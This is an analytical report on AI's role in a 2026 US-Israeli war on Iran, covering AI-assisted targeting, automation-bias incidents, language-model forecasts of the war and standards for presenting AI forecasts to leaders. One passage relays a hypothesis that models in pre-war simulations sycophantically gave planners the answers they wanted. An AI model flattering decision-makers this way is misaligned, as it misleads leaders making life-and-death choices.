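AI's part in the military operations is much better established. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* quotes a video of 11 March in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data in seconds. He also claimed that the tools led to smarter decisions, but this is one side's praise for its own methods.

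The main tool was the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in. It combines satellite images with other surveillance data, suggests targets with their coordinates and assesses the damage after a strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an analysis published in Newsweek on 26 November, reports that American and Israeli forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (NewsAgo, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations alleged that AI from Palantir and Anthropic had selected some 2,000 targets in four days. The number is plausible, but the claim that AI selected the targets, rather than suggesting them for people to choose from, is an assertion by one side in the war.

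Some evidence suggests that people relied too much on AI when choosing targets. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so this explanation is not officially confirmed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

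Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of the Newsweek analysis, relays a second case, which CNN reported in September. American officials wrongly believed, because of intelligence produced by AI, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the mistake only after moving forces to make the ship submit to inspection. If both accounts are accurate, they are serious examples of automation bias, but neither involved a forecast of how a society would behave.

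### Did AI misjudge Iranian society?

At a University of Tehran conference in August, President Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran said that the enemy had expected famine, looting and social collapse. Vestnik Kavkaza quotes him as saying that the enemy's calculations were "based on AI data, information obtained from spy networks, and agents". This is a claim by one side in the war, and the quoted remarks include no evidence for it. Pezeshkian also has an interest in portraying his enemies as people who understand Iran only through machines.

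Even he named AI as one of several sources, but reports left out the human ones as the claim spread. Proto Thema's *Πεζεσκιάν*, a Greek report on the speech, reproduces an Al Jazeera news alert stating only that the United States and Israel attacked "using AI data".

In News.ru's *Нейросеть подвела США при планировании войны против Ирана*, the Russian military commentator Alexei Leonkov claims that the Pentagon used Claude to plan the conditions for a revolution in Iran, and that every scenario it produced was wrong. He offers no evidence. ITnews' *Війна з Іраном могла початися через "психоз" ШІ*, a Ukrainian article from April, suggests only as a hypothesis that models in pre-war simulations produced the answers planners wanted to hear, including that the regime would fall quickly. This is possible, because models can be sycophantic, but the article cites no such simulation.

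No public evidence shows that an AI forecast of Iranian society shaped the decision to attack, and the reporting traces the expectation of an uprising to Barnea and his service. But the records are secret, and Mossad or the CIA could have used a model in its analysis without any minister knowing. According to Wattan's summary of the Newsweek analysis, Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, warns that machines now influence decisions before those decisions reach a human official. Her warning is a good reason to ask for the records, but it isn't evidence that a model was used in this case.

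### What language models forecast

All the public forecasts by language models date from after the attack. A week into the war, journalists gave the commercial version of Claude the American government's stated aims and asked how likely they were to be achieved. Its estimates, reported in CNN Portugal's *Simulámos um ataque ao Irão com a IA usada pelo Pentágono* (2026), were less than 10% for a stable new government and 15–25% for the collapse of the regime. It rated prolonged chaos, with the regime weakened but not replaced, as the most likely outcome.

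This answer was close to what happened, which is evidence against the idea that Claude was bound to predict a quick victory. But the journalists had no access to the Pentagon's version of Claude or to its classified data. By then, the model could also draw on a week of news in which no uprising had begun. An officer who asked how to make an uprising succeed might have received a much more hopeful answer.

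In May, during a truce, RAND used a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting to estimate a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. Mint describes the figure as higher than many experts would give. The Economist had asked about a popular uprising, which is a different event, because a coup could replace the regime without one and an uprising could fail. If the risk was spread evenly over the period, RAND's forecast implies a chance of only about 3% for the weeks left after 4 December. If the government survives until the new year, RAND's Brier score on this question will be 0.04, while an expert who said 5% will get a better score of 0.0025, which would slightly support the sceptics.

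The most detailed test is *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), by a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested Claude on Polymarket questions. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, such as the first strikes and the appointment of the new supreme leader, and gathered news articles published before each one. They put 42 checkable questions to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked for a probability for each. They determined the correct answers from what had happened by mid-March, when they wrote the paper, at least a week after each moment.

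They scored the forecasts like this:

score = 1 − the average of |p − o|

The symbols are the same as in the Brier score, but here a higher score is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.50, and the five models averaged 0.72. This measure rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.58, while one who says 100% can expect 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate a model's score, and they treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning.

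| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, gas and shipping | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and nuclear issues | 13 | 0.67 |
| Iran's politics and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

The models did better on economic effects than on political decisions, as one would expect if prices follow more regular patterns than leaders do, but seven questions are too few to show how large the difference is. On the question closest to Barnea's forecast, whether the conflict could lead to a rebel army forming inside Iran, the models averaged 0.51, no better than answering 50%. They did worst, averaging 0.18, on whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to build nuclear weapons. The researchers think many models underestimated how far states keep to such commitments even in a crisis.

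The models' answers also depended on what the researchers asked. Using news from before the war, the models put the chance of American strikes on Iran at 75–90%. But when asked how the conflict would be resolved, they predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement and described the military build-up mainly as pressure. An aide who asked only the second question would have given a minister a much less alarming forecast.

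Li and colleagues chose this war because it began after the models' training ended, so the models could not have learned the outcome in training. However, they still seem to have been given some later news. One question, set at the moment of the first American and Israeli strikes, was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude gave 95%, the highest of the five, but its answer mentioned that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, although by the study's timeline he took over three days later. The leak may have occurred because the researchers copied articles from news sites, which often update a page after publishing it. Some of the early scores are therefore probably too high.

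One forecast that the researchers could not check in March has since proved correct. At the last of the 11 moments, the models' forecasts were broadly for a fragile pause in the fighting within four to eight weeks and no lasting settlement for months or years. The ceasefire came about four and a half weeks later, and there was still no settlement in December. The ranges were wide, but a leader who had planned for them would have been better prepared than one who expected a quick revolt.

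### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong things?

The war neither confirms nor refutes Roff's warning that leaders would rely too heavily on AI forecasts of social behaviour, because nobody has shown that Trump or Netanyahu received one. Testing the warning would require the system's forecast, its past record, and what the leader believed before and after seeing the forecast. None of these is public. The accounts of Minab and the Chinese ship suggest that military staff can trust AI too much under pressure, which makes her warning more plausible.

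There is better evidence that the leaders overrode sound advice. Two newspapers, reporting five months apart, cited officials who said Trump had heard the main objections. Güngör adds that Vice President JD Vance argued for negotiating first, and that Trump dismissed concerns about munitions by suggesting the military could handle any problems. But "overrode" is slightly too strong for the uprising forecast, because Trump had conflicting advice from two allied governments and seems to have preferred the more hopeful version. He may also have thought that damaging Iran's nuclear programme justified an attack even if an uprising was unlikely, and a forecast of protests could not settle whether it did.

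On this evidence, both leaders relied too much on a forecast of social behaviour, but it came from a spy chief. It had several of the weaknesses that Roff found in AI systems. It depended on an uncertain reading of what Iranians felt and on the belief that someone who knows what a society will do can also steer it, and removing AI from the advice would not have fixed either problem.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, gave O'Connor a different explanation, saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Despite the title of O'Connor's article, former officials told him that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. The systems produced targets quickly, but nobody had built them to work out whether destroying those targets would make Iran give in. In July, Cooper reported that the list of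 targets was mostly exhausted, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios, but the war continued.

Feldstein's explanation is an outside expert's judgment. It explains how the war was fought better than why it began, since most of the impressive strike counts came after the war started. Confidence in the technology may have played some part before the war, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January. Trump was still measuring success by speed on 3 December, when he wrote that the United States had won its war in Venezuela "in one day" and could end this one "very quickly".

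## Rules and working practices for using forecasts

A forecast of an uprising can help to start a war, but the best-known American rules on military AI, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, do not apply to it. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, not systems that analyse intelligence or rank courses of action for a commander. They think such systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume that human judgment is safe as long as the system only advises. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but did not tell it to cover advisory systems.

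### American standards for analysis

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees America's intelligence agencies, sets out the main rules for forecasts in their reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The directive does not mention AI, but it applies to all the agencies' analysis, however they produce it. The National Intelligence University traces the directive's rules on uncertainty partly to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether analysts express uncertainty properly. ODNI issued the directive in 2007 and revised it in 2015, and its *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in April 2026.

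Analysts who put a probability into words must use one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

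Forecasts of 56% and 78% are both "likely", but one of 81% is "very likely".

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence for that estimate. We can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with only one unreliable source might also put the chance of a coup at 50%, but with low confidence. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a minister who reads "we have high confidence that protests are likely" may think the protests are nearly certain.

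Analysts should also describe the quality of their sources and methods, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgments. For a forecasting model, describing the method could reasonably include describing its training data and past accuracy, but the directive does not say this explicitly. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* says agencies still have to answer questions including how to source AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

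Each agency must review its reports against these standards and submit a status report every year. The directive does not require anyone to score forecasts against events, so an agency could probably do well in these reviews even if its forecasts were badly calibrated.

### What happened to the 2024 framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from issuing analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. It also set duties for "high-impact" uses, including any in which AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. This definition would have covered a forecast that was the main reason for sending troops, but perhaps not one that an analyst had weighed against embassy cables.

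For high-impact uses, agencies had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives and test it in realistic conditions. They also had to train operators in how the system was likely to fail and take steps against automation bias. The framework banned agencies from inferring a person's emotional state from data about them without a lawful and justified reason. An agency would have needed such a reason to score individual protesters' posts for anger, the kind of measurement that Roff criticised.

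The framework has almost certainly lapsed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum that had called for it, along with "associated guidance". The new memorandum did not name the framework, and in July the intelligence agencies' web page *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* still listed it, but that does not show it is in force.

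The loss of the warning to readers matters because Semafor had reported two months earlier that the CIA had produced an intelligence report without human involvement. Directive 203 still requires analysts to identify their methods, which gives readers some protection.

The June memo orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires testing, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It has no equivalent of the warning to readers or the steps against automation bias. Such rules could be in the new governance policy or a classified annex, both of which were due by early September. A curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations was due a month later. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memo of paying "lip service" to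 constitutional rights.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. A foreign ministry that uses a protest-forecasting system only for national-security advice therefore has to rely on national rules. If the police also used that system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act could apply to their use.

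### What British officials wanted to know

British analysts work under standards that grew out of two inquiries into the Iraq war. They express likelihood with a scale called the Probability Yardstick and state their confidence separately. In 2023 the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ asked the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, how analysts should present intelligence that AI had helped to produce. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues interviewed officials, held focus groups and ran an exercise. In the exercise, 16 senior officials received the invented output of an AI system during a simulated threat to an election.

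The officials examined the AI's output much more closely than they usually do other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them, and wanted other sources to confirm its findings. Officials with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one without it said afterwards that they had not felt confident enough to make a decision.

Hughes and colleagues therefore propose reports that any minister can understand, with technical details available on request. Before a major decision, an expert could also give leaders a short briefing on the system's limits. They also propose standard wording for AI-related uncertainty, training for analysts, basic briefings for leaders and their staff, and formal accreditation of AI systems.

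They also suggest that analysts reduce a model's error rates in stages to one rating of statistical confidence, which then informs the wording of the report. This would spare ministers a page of numbers, but one rating can hide the difference between how many onsets a model catches and how many of its warnings are false. The invented conflict model caught 80% of onsets, but six of every seven warnings were false alarms. A minister needs the second figure to decide whether to act on a warning, and the first to judge whether the absence of a warning means safety.

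The exercise is good evidence of what officials ask for, but it did not test whether the proposals improve decisions. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as they get used to AI, and think the expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Familiarity is a poor reason to drop the briefings, because people stop checking systems they are used to, whether or not those systems are reliable. A good record on similar questions would be a better reason.

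### Safeguards for commanders

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes proposals for military commanders. It distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are no accurate models and little direct data. It warns that no system can remove the uncertainty from a question such as "What will the enemy do?"

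CSET wants commanders to decide in advance when and where their staff may use a system, and to adjust these limits as the risks change. Operators would need training, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination. Each unit would renew its certification regularly and have an officer responsible for AI, who would record system faults and users' mistakes, much as the armed forces already record accidents.

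Accident reports work well when a system identifies the wrong building, but less well for forecasts. A single outcome cannot show that a 20% forecast was wrong, so the officer would have to keep every forecast, including those that seemed to go well.

CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* adds that senior decision-makers should help develop and test the systems they will rely on. A minister could spend an hour giving her own probabilities for 20 past cases, then compare them with the system's forecasts and the outcomes. She would see the system make mistakes before she had to use it in a crisis, and might be less likely to abandon it after its first false alarm.

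### Which practices work?

Agencies can adopt several working practices without waiting for new rules, although the evidence for them is uneven.

Stating the base rate beside a forecast helps a leader see when a probability that seems low, such as 20%, is four times the usual figure. In the IARPA tournaments, volunteers randomly assigned to a short training course that covered base rates made more accurate forecasts than untrained volunteers. This supports teaching base rates to forecasters. It is less certain that ministers decide better when they see the base rate, but adding it takes only a few words.

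A scored record shows whether a system's forecasts are well calibrated, and forecasters can use it to correct later forecasts. The evidence for keeping such a record is strong. Mandel and Barnes found that this kind of correction greatly reduced the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, and Metaculus improved its bots' scores in a similar way. The record has to stay current, since models can get worse as the world changes. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning models performed worse over time in 91% of cases.

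The scores are only as reliable as the list of events used to calculate them, so someone has to check that list by hand. EMBERS's developers found the faulty source in Brazil this way, though this is only one case of the practice working. Few agencies have the staff to check every event, so checking a random sample each month is more realistic.

If a minister decides in advance how high a probability must be before she acts, she cannot move the threshold later to suit a policy she already favours. Aid agencies do something similar when they agree to release money once a flood forecast passes a set level. There is little evidence that such thresholds improve decisions about unrest. Unlike floods, protesters and police react to forecasts, and an analyst who knows the threshold is 40% may be tempted to write 39% or 41% to influence the decision. The minister should therefore be free to depart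 from the threshold, provided she records her reason.

An analyst who writes down her own forecast before seeing the AI's protects hers from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, combining independent answers from people and AI did better than three people voting. Recording and scoring both the analyst's forecasts and the AI's can show how much weight hers deserve.

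Training is meant to keep leaders from trusting forecasts blindly or rejecting them all. In the 2025 survey of NATO officials, two minutes of training improved their estimates, but the survey did not test whether the improvement lasted or affected real decisions. A general lecture on AI could backfire, since in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. Practice with scored forecasts is probably a safer use of the time.

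### Rewriting "78% risk of unrest"

Suppose the foreign minister's draft briefing contains only the words "78% risk of unrest" (the number is invented). She cannot tell what counts as unrest, where or when it might happen, or how much to trust the figure.

The analyst first looks up what the system was forecasting, which was a protest of at least 10,000 people in the capital on a single day between 1 and 30 May. The base rate for protests of that size is 5% a month.

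Next she checks the system's record. In 50 earlier cases where it forecast a chance of about 78%, protests followed 31 times, or 62%. With only 50 cases, the true rate could easily be from about 48% to 74%, but the system has probably been overconfident. Before seeing its forecast, she had written down her own estimate of 58%. She has no evidence that either is the better forecaster, so she averages 62% and 58% and gets 60%.

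Both 78% and 60% count as "likely" under the American standards, so the word alone would have hidden the correction. She therefore gives the word and the number together:

> A protest of at least 10,000 people in the capital is likely (about 60%) between 1 and 30 May, compared with 5% in a typical month. This is above the 40% at which you agreed to postpone your visit. The estimate combines our analyst's forecast with an AI forecast, which we lowered because the system has been overconfident. We have moderate confidence in the estimate because few of the system's past cases came from this country. It does not measure the chance of violence, and we cannot use it to judge whether cheaper fuel would prevent a protest. We will revise it after the union votes on 12 May.

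The first paragraph must make sense on its own in case an editor cuts the rest. It gives the minister the event, place, dates, probability, base rate and the decision the forecast affects. The second paragraph states the confidence separately from the likelihood, as Directive 203 requires. The 50 past cases and the calculation can go in an annex for anyone who wants to check them.

The minister may still decide to travel, perhaps because the visit could settle a dispute that matters more than the risk. If she does, she will know from the briefing that a large protest is more likely than not.

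### The case for moving faster

Careful procedures take time, and some intelligence officials think their agencies have too little of it. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports CIA director John Ratcliffe's argument that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realise it.

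The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* points out that the American standards date from a time when information was scarce and secret, but leaders can now buy analysis from many companies. If official analysts are too slow, a minister may turn to a commercial forecast that nobody in her government has checked. The essay proposes modernising the standards while keeping their core principles.

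Analysts can breach British standards by refusing to use AI. The standards require analysis to be comprehensive, and Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts who ignore useful AI tools may miss patterns in data that no person has time to read.

Ignoring a good forecast also leads to losses. Suppose an embassy faces 100 similar situations and violence follows in 3 of them. As in the earlier example, an evacuation costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, so the threshold for evacuating is a 5% chance of violence. Without a forecast, the ministry knows only the base rate of 3%, so it never evacuates and loses 60. A good model flags 10 situations, including 2 of the 3 that turn violent. If the ministry evacuates each time, it spends 10 on evacuations and loses 20 in the violence the model missed, for a total of 30. That is half the loss without forecasts, even though eight of the ten evacuations were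 unnecessary.

If the model were worthless and its 10 alarms fell at random, the expected total would be 64, only 4 more than with no model. So when precautions are cheap, a government can lose far more by ignoring a good model than by trying a bad one. But if the response to each alarm were a military intervention that cost 10 and averted a loss of 12, the government would lose by acting on the alarms. Even with the good model, ten interventions would cost 100 and avert losses of only 24.

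The argument for speed is therefore strong for precautions and for deciding what analysts read, but weak for the use of force. Agencies can also start using a system before they trust it, by running it alongside their analysts for a year, sealing its forecasts and scoring them before any leader acts on one. An agency that starts early will have a longer record when a crisis comes. The June 2026 memo calls for officials to plan an AI test range for national security, which could host such trials if Congress funds it.
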